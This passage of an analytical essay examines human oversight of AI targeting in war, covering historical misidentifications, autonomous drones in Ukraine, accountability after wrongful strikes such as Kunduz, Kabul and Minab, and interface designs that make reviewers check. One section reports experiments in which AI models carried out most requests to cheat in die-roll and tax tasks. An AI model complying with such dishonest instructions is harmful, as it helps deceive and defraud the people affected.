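On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew told their captain that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to the inquiry,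 the system could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people.

The error began when a sailor's identification equipment stayed trained on the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the crew concluded that they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter. Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although that person's own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect.

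The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the false reports without looking at the screen directly in front of him. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time. The captain had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and spent most of that time directing the gun battle.

The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only information. Senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe doubted that any one piece of information would have settled the question. The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. He based that judgment partly on the aircraft's course relative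 to his own ship, so the comparison is suggestive but imperfect.

Instructions to crews would be better if they distinguished a system's direct measurements from its software's inferences. Telling crews only to trust the machine more, or only to trust it less, might have saved either the airliner or the Tornado, but not both. The Vincennes crew should have believed the radar measurement of the airliner's altitude, while the Patriot crew needed to question a classification that software had inferred from the Tornado's flight path.

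Both crews thought they were under attack, so neither case shows how supervisors behave when they face little personal risk. A US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The captain of the Vincennes was operating under rules that the Navy had revised after an attack on another American ship, the USS Stark. The revised rules stressed commanders' duty to protect their crews and did not require them to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Both cases fit the earlier argument that danger, and blame for failing to stop an attacker, can make people fire on weaker evidence.

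### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian attack drones now have a function called target lock. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the operator finds and marks a target on the video feed, and the drone's software tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the link in the final seconds, the drone still attacks.

A drone that does only this is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person has selected the target. But once the link fails, the operator can no longer stop the attack and may not even see a civilian walk up to the vehicle. This danger is much smaller than that of sending a drone to search for an hour, because it lasts only seconds and a person has already examined the target.

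According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. An early example may be Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's statement that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along planned routes, and activated their warheads automatically when they detected targets. Bombers parked on a military airfield are close to the easiest case for the person activating a weapon, because they are distinctive and stay in a known place.

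UNIAN also quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that all the systems now in use keep a human in the loop to a considerable extent. This is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report unless people mean different things by choosing a target. A drone that attacks a vehicle in an area its operator picked could fit either description.

Developers are fairly frank about the limits of the technology. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet said it left the final strike decision to an operator. Companies have a reason to tell a foreign newspaper that an operator decides, but Matviyuk also admitted a weakness in the product.

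Matviyuk's figure measures how many real targets the software finds, not how many of the things it attacks are real targets. A drone that finds every tank in a forest would still be dangerous if it also attacked tractors, while one that missed half the tanks but never mistook a tractor for one would be less useful but fairly safe. Anyone deciding whether to let a drone search alone needs to know what share of the things it attacks are real targets, and Matviyuk didn't give that figure.

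The software's confidence rating is no substitute for human supervision, because it can be far too high. Military Times cites an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 while reporting 90% confidence. Current systems may be much better, but a commander who had set that system to attack only at 80% confidence or higher would have had very little protection against mistaken attacks.

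### Cheating through a machine

Activating a weapon with broad instructions might also make people less scrupulous, because they never have to state the harm they are asking for. The best evidence for something like this comes from experiments on lying for money. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report 10 die rolls and paid them one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

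In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some told the machine exactly what to report for each roll. Others chose a set of example reports to train it on, and others set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following exact rules | about 75% |
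| A machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study let people choose whether to delegate and found much the same among those who did. The moral discomfort of cheating is a form of personal risk, and Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions reduce it, because people can get the dishonest result without spelling it out.

The figure for the dial probably overstates deliberate cheating. Only one of the seven settings left the total unchanged, so a person choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have just picked a middle setting. The fall from 95% to 75% with exact rules is harder to explain that way.

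When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no significant difference in the die task between how much they asked machines and other people to cheat, and only a small one in a task about evading tax. Human and AI agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

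Those models are now old, and explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance. Delegation can also have the opposite effect in other tasks. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

The results about vague goals apply only weakly to the use of force. The participants were anonymous, stood to gain at most 25 cents and hurt nobody they could see. A commander gains no money from a wrongful strike, may face an inquiry, and knows that people could die. Current weapons also mostly attack specified types of target, which is closer to the exact rules than to the dial. The comparison would be stronger if commanders could tell a weapon to "suppress enemy activity" in a district and leave it to work out how.

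The finding about obedience seems more relevant. A soldier ordered to fire on a market may refuse, as many of the human agents did when the stakes were much smaller. A drone's image-recognition software cannot refuse, so an autonomous weapon removes one of the people who might have.

### Whether autonomy makes attacks more frequent

No study appears to have measured whether autonomous weapons lead governments to use force more often. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of accidental escalation but offers no data on how often attacks occur. The long record of air defence weapons is little help either, because they mostly fire when something approaches, so how often they fire depends largely on the enemy.

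The evidence that drones make force easier to use only partly supports the inference that autonomy would make it easier still. Remote control already protects a pilot in a distant ground station, and autonomy can hardly make that pilot much safer. If leaders use drones more because they fear losing soldiers, remote control should already produce most of that effect. Autonomy could add more where it replaces soldiers who still face danger, such as Ukrainian drone operators near the front.

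Autonomy could also increase attacks by making them cheaper and more likely to succeed. UNIAN reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way for a smaller army to let one person control many drones. Suppose jamming stops 60 of every 100 drones, and target lock cuts that to 20. The same 100 launches then produce 80 completed attacks instead of 40. Alternatively, a commander could launch only 50 drones and still complete 40 attacks. The choice depends on how many targets the commander has and wants to hit, which is probably a great many in a war against an invading army.

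More completed attacks would not in themselves be overuse. Researchers could test whether autonomy leads to overuse by comparing similar units with and without it, recording launches, hits and what each drone struck. Ukraine's army may already have much of this information.

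## What happens to supervisors after a wrongful strike

Whether a supervisor gains from checking an AI's recommendation depends partly on what happens to them after a mistake. In the checking condition, q is the probability that the supervisor suffers for a wrongful strike, and L is how much they lose if they do. The earlier examples used q = 0.25 and L = 100 for illustration. The public record suggests that, for formal punishment of American supervisors, q is much lower and L is fairly small.

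Punishment is rare partly because it takes several steps. Someone has to discover that the strike hit the wrong people, the military has to accept that it was responsible, investigators have to trace the error to an individual, and a commander or prosecutor has to act. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 50%, 40% and 20%, the chance of punishment, q, would be only 2%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, a check that catches 80% of errors and takes 1 unit of effort would be worthwhile for the supervisor only if the penalty exceeded 625 units.

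### When a mistaken strike is a crime

Most war crimes require intent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked that intent. A commander who bombs a school, sincerely believing it is a barracks, has not intentionally attacked civilians, whether the belief came from an old map, a colleague or an AI.

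Some courts accept recklessness instead. In the Galić case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as wilful. The UN mission on Iran reasoned similarly about Minab, saying that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure would put the United States in breach of the laws of war but would not necessarily make any individual criminally liable.

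Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, so a supervisor who checks a recommendation, finds the evidence doubtful and strikes anyway is in more legal danger than one who never looked. This gives supervisors a reason not to check. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that ignorance was deliberate, especially if the software displayed a high-confidence recommendation. International law also sets no error rate at which relying on software becomes reckless.

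The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, but its own military law covers carelessness, since neither dereliction of duty nor negligent homicide requires intent. A military prosecutor could therefore charge an officer who approved a strike without doing the required checks, even if the officer honestly believed the target was valid.

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. In 1945 an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that a military commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

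Proving that a commander should have known about a crime is easier than proving intent, but a subordinate generally must have committed one first. If the analyst and the operator both made honest mistakes, the commander may have no crime to answer for. An autonomous weapon can't commit the crime either, because a machine has no criminal intent. Distance can also help the commander. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had made too little allowance for the difficulties of commanding remotely.

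### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users can no longer predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers did not choose that attack, and neither they nor the commander who launched the weapon could have foreseen it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible, and that armies should not use such weapons because a just war requires someone to answer for each death.

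One reply is that commanders already answer for weapons they can't fully predict. An artillery officer knows some shells will stray, and accepts that risk by firing. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in 2015 and proposed that a senior officer could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That officer would have a strong reason to demand good testing. But if the weapon did something no test could have revealed, the officer would be punished for bad luck, which is the unfairness Sparrow objected to.

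The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that the nearest human will be blamed for a failure even if that person had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A plausible example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking away from the road, but Uber had relied on one person to stay alert in a car that seldom needed help.

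The two arguments imply opposite errors. If nobody answers for a wrongful strike, q is close to zero, and supervisors will check too little and approve too much. If the nearest operator always answers for it, q may be high for someone who had almost no chance of catching the error. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a check takes one unit of effort. A supervisor who can catch 80% of its errors will check if the expected penalty for a wrongful strike exceeds 12.5 units. An operator who can catch only 5%, because the underlying intelligence is on someone else's screen, will check only if it exceeds 200. If the expected penalty is 100, this operator faces an average penalty of 10 units per approval, and a check reduces that by only 0.5. The operator is safer refusing, unless refusing also brings blame.

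After a wrongful strike, an operator can take the blame while designers and political leaders escape it. The operator may not expect this. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids can weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility, and the Belgian cadets described earlier felt less responsible when an AI helped them. A supervisor may therefore feel little responsibility when approving a strike and still be the person investigators turn to afterwards.

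### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. They had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites. Shortly before firing, they sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed the match with the hospital's coordinates.

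The military found that 16 people, including a general, had made errors or broken rules, and announced their punishments in April 2016. One officer lost a command and had to leave Afghanistan, and the others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, acknowledged that some of those involved had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crimes" was usually reserved for intentional acts. MSF said the punishments were out of proportion to the harm. A reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion, so L was not trivial, but it was far smaller than a civilian could expect for carelessly killing 42 people.

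Nobody was punished for the Kabul strike of August 2021. The military's top officer at first called the strike "righteous". The New York Times then showed that the driver who died worked for an aid group, and Good Authority notes that General McKenzie cited that investigation when he admitted the mistake. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying out the strike, but found no violation of law. He left discipline to commanders. McKenzie, who had been in charge of the command that carried out the strike, and another general recommended changes to procedures but no punishments, and the defence secretary agreed.

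Neither the Kunduz strike nor the Kabul strike began with an AI's recommendation, so AI does not explain the gap in responsibility after Kabul. Several people each contributed to that error, and investigators judged that no one's part amounted to misconduct. AI may add to this problem. The American record also gives little support to the fear that supervisors will be scapegoated. After Kunduz, people at several levels received mild punishments, and investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet.

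Both cases were famous, unlike most strikes. Azmat Khan of the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of civilian deaths reported after air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The Pentagon had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. None of the documents recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. If each credible case had carried a 1.4% chance of discipline, the chance of finding none in 216 would have been only about 5%, so the true chance of discipline was probably lower than 1.4%.

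That estimate covers all strikes known to have killed civilians, many of which may have been lawful attacks on valid targets. The chance of punishment for a strike on the wrong target could be higher, and other files may record some punishments. But q would have to be many times higher to reach the 25% in the earlier example. Guilt, which an operator can feel without any investigation, may well be a larger part of their personal risk than any formal penalty.

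### After Minab

By early December 2026 the Pentagon had announced no punishments for the Minab strike and had not published its investigation. In a July letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators demanded the complete, unredacted findings and a plan to prevent another such strike. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in October about civilian deaths in Iran. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over its final report within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, and the 30 days would not start until it says the work is finished.

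Punishment may still follow, and an inquiry can be slow without being dishonest. Just Security argues that so many deaths call for a credible, thorough investigation and for holding individuals responsible where the evidence merits it. Tracing an error through years of databases and several layers of review could reasonably take longer than investigating a single drone crew.

Leniency also extends to commanders whose own soldiers are killed. On 1 March, the day after Minab, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Soldiers said that their commanders had ignored warnings about how poorly defended the site was. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's report, which is nearly 400 pages long. The readable parts recommend commendations and no discipline, but more than 50 pages are blank, so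 the report may contain criticism that the public cannot see. The soldiers' families received a copy.

### Losing the means to find mistakes

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon set up a programme to prevent and respond to civilian deaths. Its 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found in May that the department had mostly met seven of the objectives and partly met the other four by February 2025. Senior officials then proposed cutting the programme or abolishing much of it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had.

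Many of the staff left or moved to other jobs. The steering committee, which had met seven times since 2022, stopped meeting after December 2024. The Army ended funding for a data platform that was due to start operating in October 2025 and would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard format. It also stopped paying instructors who taught "red teams" to challenge planners' assumptions, including mistaken identifications of targets. The Los Angeles Times reports that headcount across several teams fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from 10 people to one.

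The programme had problems before the cuts. Departments struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions. The Joint Staff disputed some of the inspector general's conclusions and maintained the department was still meeting its legal duties. But a former head of harm assessment at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026), and Just Security reports doubts about the inspector general's political independence. If the inspector general's office did favour the administration, its criticisms of the administration are more believable.

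Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to the headline of Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). They evidently saw it as more than a threat to their careers. Officials told the inspector general that hitting the wrong target wastes weapons and increases the risk to the mission, so commanders also have selfish reasons to want mistakes found.

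The cuts, whatever their purpose, probably lowered q for everyone who approves strikes. The Intercept reports that around the time of the inspector general's review, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped with that. The Pentagon still counts some civilian casualties. In its report for 2025, it acknowledged at least 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Jack Reed's office.

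Even when the military accepts that it killed civilians, it may not know whether AI played a part. According to Military Times, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told a congressional human rights commission that the military has limited ability to determine this. The law requires an annual report on civilian casualties, but the Pentagon does not have to say whether AI contributed to them. Klasing proposed adding that requirement. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the Pentagon was asked about reportedly AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

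Without a log of what the software displayed, investigators may know who approved a strike but not why the approval seemed reasonable. They could excuse a supervisor who ignored a clear warning, creating a responsibility gap, or blame one who received no warning, making that person a moral crumple zone.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Raising q or L helps only if people respond to it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether they do in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task in which a computer aid sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice.

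The bias was strong in an earlier experiment that used the same kind of task without any special accountability. In Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map, half of them with an aid that was right 94% of the time. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students working alone. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice in 3.92 of 6 cases, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82%. The aid still helped them overall because it was usually right.

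In the 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues told some students they would have to account for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or their tracking. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit. This matters for targeting staff because their superiors can easily count how many targets they process but may never learn how many were wrong.

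Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a simulator made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the experiment had not created that feeling, and conscientiousness might explain both. Perhaps professionals already feel as accountable as an experimenter could make them. If so, extra penalties may have little effect on experienced officers and more on people who have stopped taking the task seriously.

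The study closest to targeting is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, which tested 52 students in a simulated combat identification task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability therefore seems to have kept the less reliable aid from causing extra errors. The study did not test an aid that was right 99% of the time, when people have the least incentive to check it. Most older research on accountability concerned people dealing with other people, and Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, says it is unclear whether those findings apply to current technology.

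What a supervisor has to justify may matter as much as whether they have to justify anything. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported in 1996 that people made better probability judgements when they expected to explain their reasoning, but that being judged on results did not help and could do harm. A good process can still end in a bad result, so someone judged only on results may learn to fear bad luck. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with it, so process accountability can change how people work with an AI, though sharing resources is very different from questioning a target.

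Who judges the supervisor also matters. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort but can worsen decisions when people try to anticipate what a third party wants. The Israeli officer whose superiors kept asking for more targets was accountable to them. An officer in that position who expects to have to explain every refusal, but no approvals, has a reason to approve targets.

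### Scapegoats, concealment and refusal

Critics of heavier penalties object that they would fall on the wrong people, lead people to hide mistakes, or stop supervisors from acting at all. Good evidence from other fields supports the concern about hiding mistakes. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that nurses reported more medication errors under more approachable managers, apparently because they were less afraid to admit them. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a system run by NASA. An army that punished every admitted mistake might raise the penalty supervisors face (L) but lower the chance that they receive it (q) by more, since the people who know most about a bad strike are often those who carried it out.

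In the earlier example, the supervisor who felt only a fifth of the harm to strangers had a strike threshold of 0.64. An expected penalty of 7.2 units for a wrongful strike would raise it to 0.90, the threshold of someone who counted all the harm. An expected penalty of 20 units would raise it to about 0.96, and the supervisor would start refusing strikes that ought to go ahead. People could die as a result if the targets were about to attack. But with q as low as the record suggests, American supervisors are much more likely to face too small an expected penalty than too large a one.

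Penalties for skipping a check avoid some of these problems. Suppose commanders audit 5% of approvals, and a supervisor caught approving without a proper check loses 25 units. The average penalty for skipping is then 1.25 units, more than the 1 unit of effort that checking takes. This is true however rarely the AI is wrong, and the penalty can apply before anyone is killed. It also protects a supervisor who checked carefully and was unlucky. But an auditor has to be able to tell a real check from a claimed one, and the two can easily look the same. In the image experiment, some people claimed a bonus for solving a problem themselves, then entered the AI's answer.

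## Designing systems and procedures that make supervisors check

Heavier penalties are only one way to make checking worthwhile for a supervisor. The checking condition also depends on the AI's error rate, the share of its errors that a check catches, the chance of being held to account (q) and the effort of checking. Software designers and commanders can change all of these.

In the earlier example of an AI that was wrong 4% of the time, nobody checked because a check saved the supervisor only 0.8 units and took 1 unit of effort. The table shows what happens to 1,000 recommendations if one or two of these numbers change.

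| What changes | What a check saves the supervisor | Effort of a check | Worth checking? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1 | No | 40 |
| Checking takes half the effort | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | 8 |
| A check catches 95% of errors instead of 80% | 0.95 | 1 | No | 40 |
| The chance of being held to account doubles to 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | Yes | 8 |
| The AI's error rate halves to 2% | 0.4 | 1 | No | 20 |
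| The chance of being held to account doubles and the error rate halves | 0.8 | 1 | No | 20 |

Doubling the chance that supervisors are held to account makes them start checking again, and uncaught errors fall from 4% to 0.8%. But if the army then buys a better AI, supervisors stop checking again and uncaught errors rise to 2%.

The example also assumes that supervisors start close to the point where checking is worth the effort. If q is 1%, which is possible given the American disciplinary record, doubling it raises the value of a check to only 0.06 units, too little to change anyone's behavior. Getting those supervisors to check would take several changes at once, or reasons to check that don't depend on punishment after a bad strike.

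### Making a check easier

Reviewers often won't check the date of a satellite image if they have to search another system for it. A simple remedy is to show the source image, its date and any contrary evidence beside the recommendation. At Minab, reviewers could have been shown an old picture of the naval compound next to a recent one. Without such a comparison, Albergotti reports, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

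Good evidence from outside the military supports the checking condition. In five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. They followed its wrong answers less often when an explanation made the answer easy to verify, and also when they were offered larger rewards for accuracy.

Software can easily show an image's date, but showing contrary evidence is much harder because the software has to find it first. The Decoder reports that at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, so a better screen alone would not have displayed the analyst's 2019 note about the school. People may also ignore the evidence they see, since simulations described by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that users sometimes give no weight to a decision-support system's data.

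Showing supervisors an explanation of the AI's reasoning is riskier than showing them the evidence itself. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues also warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "communications match those of known militants" sounds plausible but, unlike a dated photograph, gives a reviewer nothing to verify.

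The largest military experiment on this question is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many bystanders might die. More detailed information removed the difference, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

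This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But closing a gap in approval doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors. Removing people's reluctance prevents missed targets if the AI's recommendations are good, but produces more wrongful strikes if they are bad. Participants who knew that researchers were studying their decisions may also have taken more care than an officer with a long queue and a superior asking for more targets.

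### Catching more of the errors

A reviewer who sees "naval facility" above a photograph may look for signs of a naval facility. To prevent this, the software could hide its label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. An analyst who saw only a recent image of the Minab site, with its painted walls and football pitch, might well have written "school".

In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about meals, including having them decide before they saw the advice. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first doesn't always prevent overreliance, since participants in the drone experiments did so and still often deferred to random advice.

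The method also fails when reviewers can't form an independent view. Nobody can tell from a man's photograph whether years of phone records show that he is a militant. To judge such targets, reviewers would need access to the records and enough time to read them.

A second reviewer can help if they do not know the first reviewer's verdict. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Other examiners confirmed the match knowing that a colleague had already made it. Itiel Dror and colleagues later showed five experienced examiners pairs of prints that each had matched years before, and suggested that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample was very small, but the experiment shows how strongly expectations can affect the judgment of even experienced examiners.

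If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 1.6 of the 40 bad recommendations get past both. If the second defers to the first, 8 do. Blind review doesn't guarantee the better result, since both reviewers may consult the same faulty database, as at Minab, or each may leave the work to the other. An essay from the Modern War Institute argues that ownership of judgement diffuses along with responsibility. A second review can also double the staff time, and someone has to settle disagreements.

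Planting known false targets among the real ones addresses people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Many airports address the same problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows screeners whether they caught the fake.

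Suppose commanders plant false targets that make up 6% of a reviewer's queue, and the reviewer always receives a 25-unit penalty for approving one. If checking catches 80% of the planted targets, it reduces the reviewer's penalty by an average of 1.2 units per target checked. That reduction outweighs the effort of checking, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

A fake target planted to test reviewers could reach a weapon. The software would have to remove every fake before an approval becomes an order, and there is less chance to catch a mistake when the system writes and sends the order itself. The fakes would also have to resemble real errors, such as a clinic still labeled as a military site. If they have a recognizable format, reviewers will learn to spot fakes instead of bad targets.

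### Keeping a record of each approval

A useful log would record what the screen showed and for how long, which evidence the reviewer opened, and who approved the target. Investigators could then trace an error to a person more easily. War on the Rocks points out that the review of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators could not learn from an error in this way if nobody could follow how an AI reached its recommendation.

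Reviewers can also use logs to find problems before a disaster. Gaube and colleagues recommend a layer of oversight that examines a system's results over days or weeks, in addition to the people who watch individual outputs. A reviewer at this level might notice that a unit approves 99% of the system's recommendations within 30 seconds, or that most rejected targets come from one outdated source.

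Recording people does not necessarily change what they do. In a trial of more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned body cameras to some officers and found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints. An earlier, much smaller trial in Rialto, California, had found a large drop in both. A targeting log might likewise change little if nobody reads it until journalists report deaths from a strike.

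Commanders can also misuse logs. If they use them to rank reviewers by targets processed, they make reviewers accountable for speed. In the flight-task experiments, accountability for accuracy reduced automation bias, but accountability for speed did not. If the log records viewing time, reviewers can inflate it by leaving an image open while they do something else. Random audits in which a second person redoes the check take more work but are harder to cheat.

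Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would give commanders a strong reason to find the error quickly, but it would also give them a reason not to report the harm and give an enemy a reason to fabricate reports of harm. A narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets that depend on the same source as the mistaken one. After Minab, that would have meant checking other Iranian sites with old entries in the same database while the rest of the campaign continued.

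### Removing errors before review

Software could stop some bad recommendations before they reach a supervisor, for example by blocking any planned target whose newest image is more than, say, 90 days old. The picture used for the Minab strike was reportedly seven years old, so a simple date rule would have blocked the strike without any AI. Such a rule would require a great deal of new imagery, and someone would still have to look at it.

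Software could also compare targets with public information. The Decoder mentions a proposed automatic check against services such as Google Maps, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But an enemy can edit a public map to label a missile depot as a kindergarten. When the software finds a mismatch, it should therefore send the target to a person instead of deleting it.

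Tests are most useful when they match the conditions of use. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy, about 60% in the Pentagon's older figures, fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The current version may be much better, but a single average would still not show such differences. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers document their tests, training data and known failures before the military buys a system. For example, it says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well in Russia or Germany.

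Supervisors can also choose better what to check if they know where an AI fails. Suppose the AI with the 4% error rate gets 2% of 900 recommendations wrong in clear weather and 22% of 100 wrong in dust, making 40 errors in all. A supervisor who knows only the average checks nothing, but one who knows both rates finds it well worth checking the 100 recommendations made in dust, and catches about 18 of the 22 errors. Checking this tenth of the recommendations cuts total errors from 40 to about 22 without any improvement in the AI.

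### What changed in Maven after Minab

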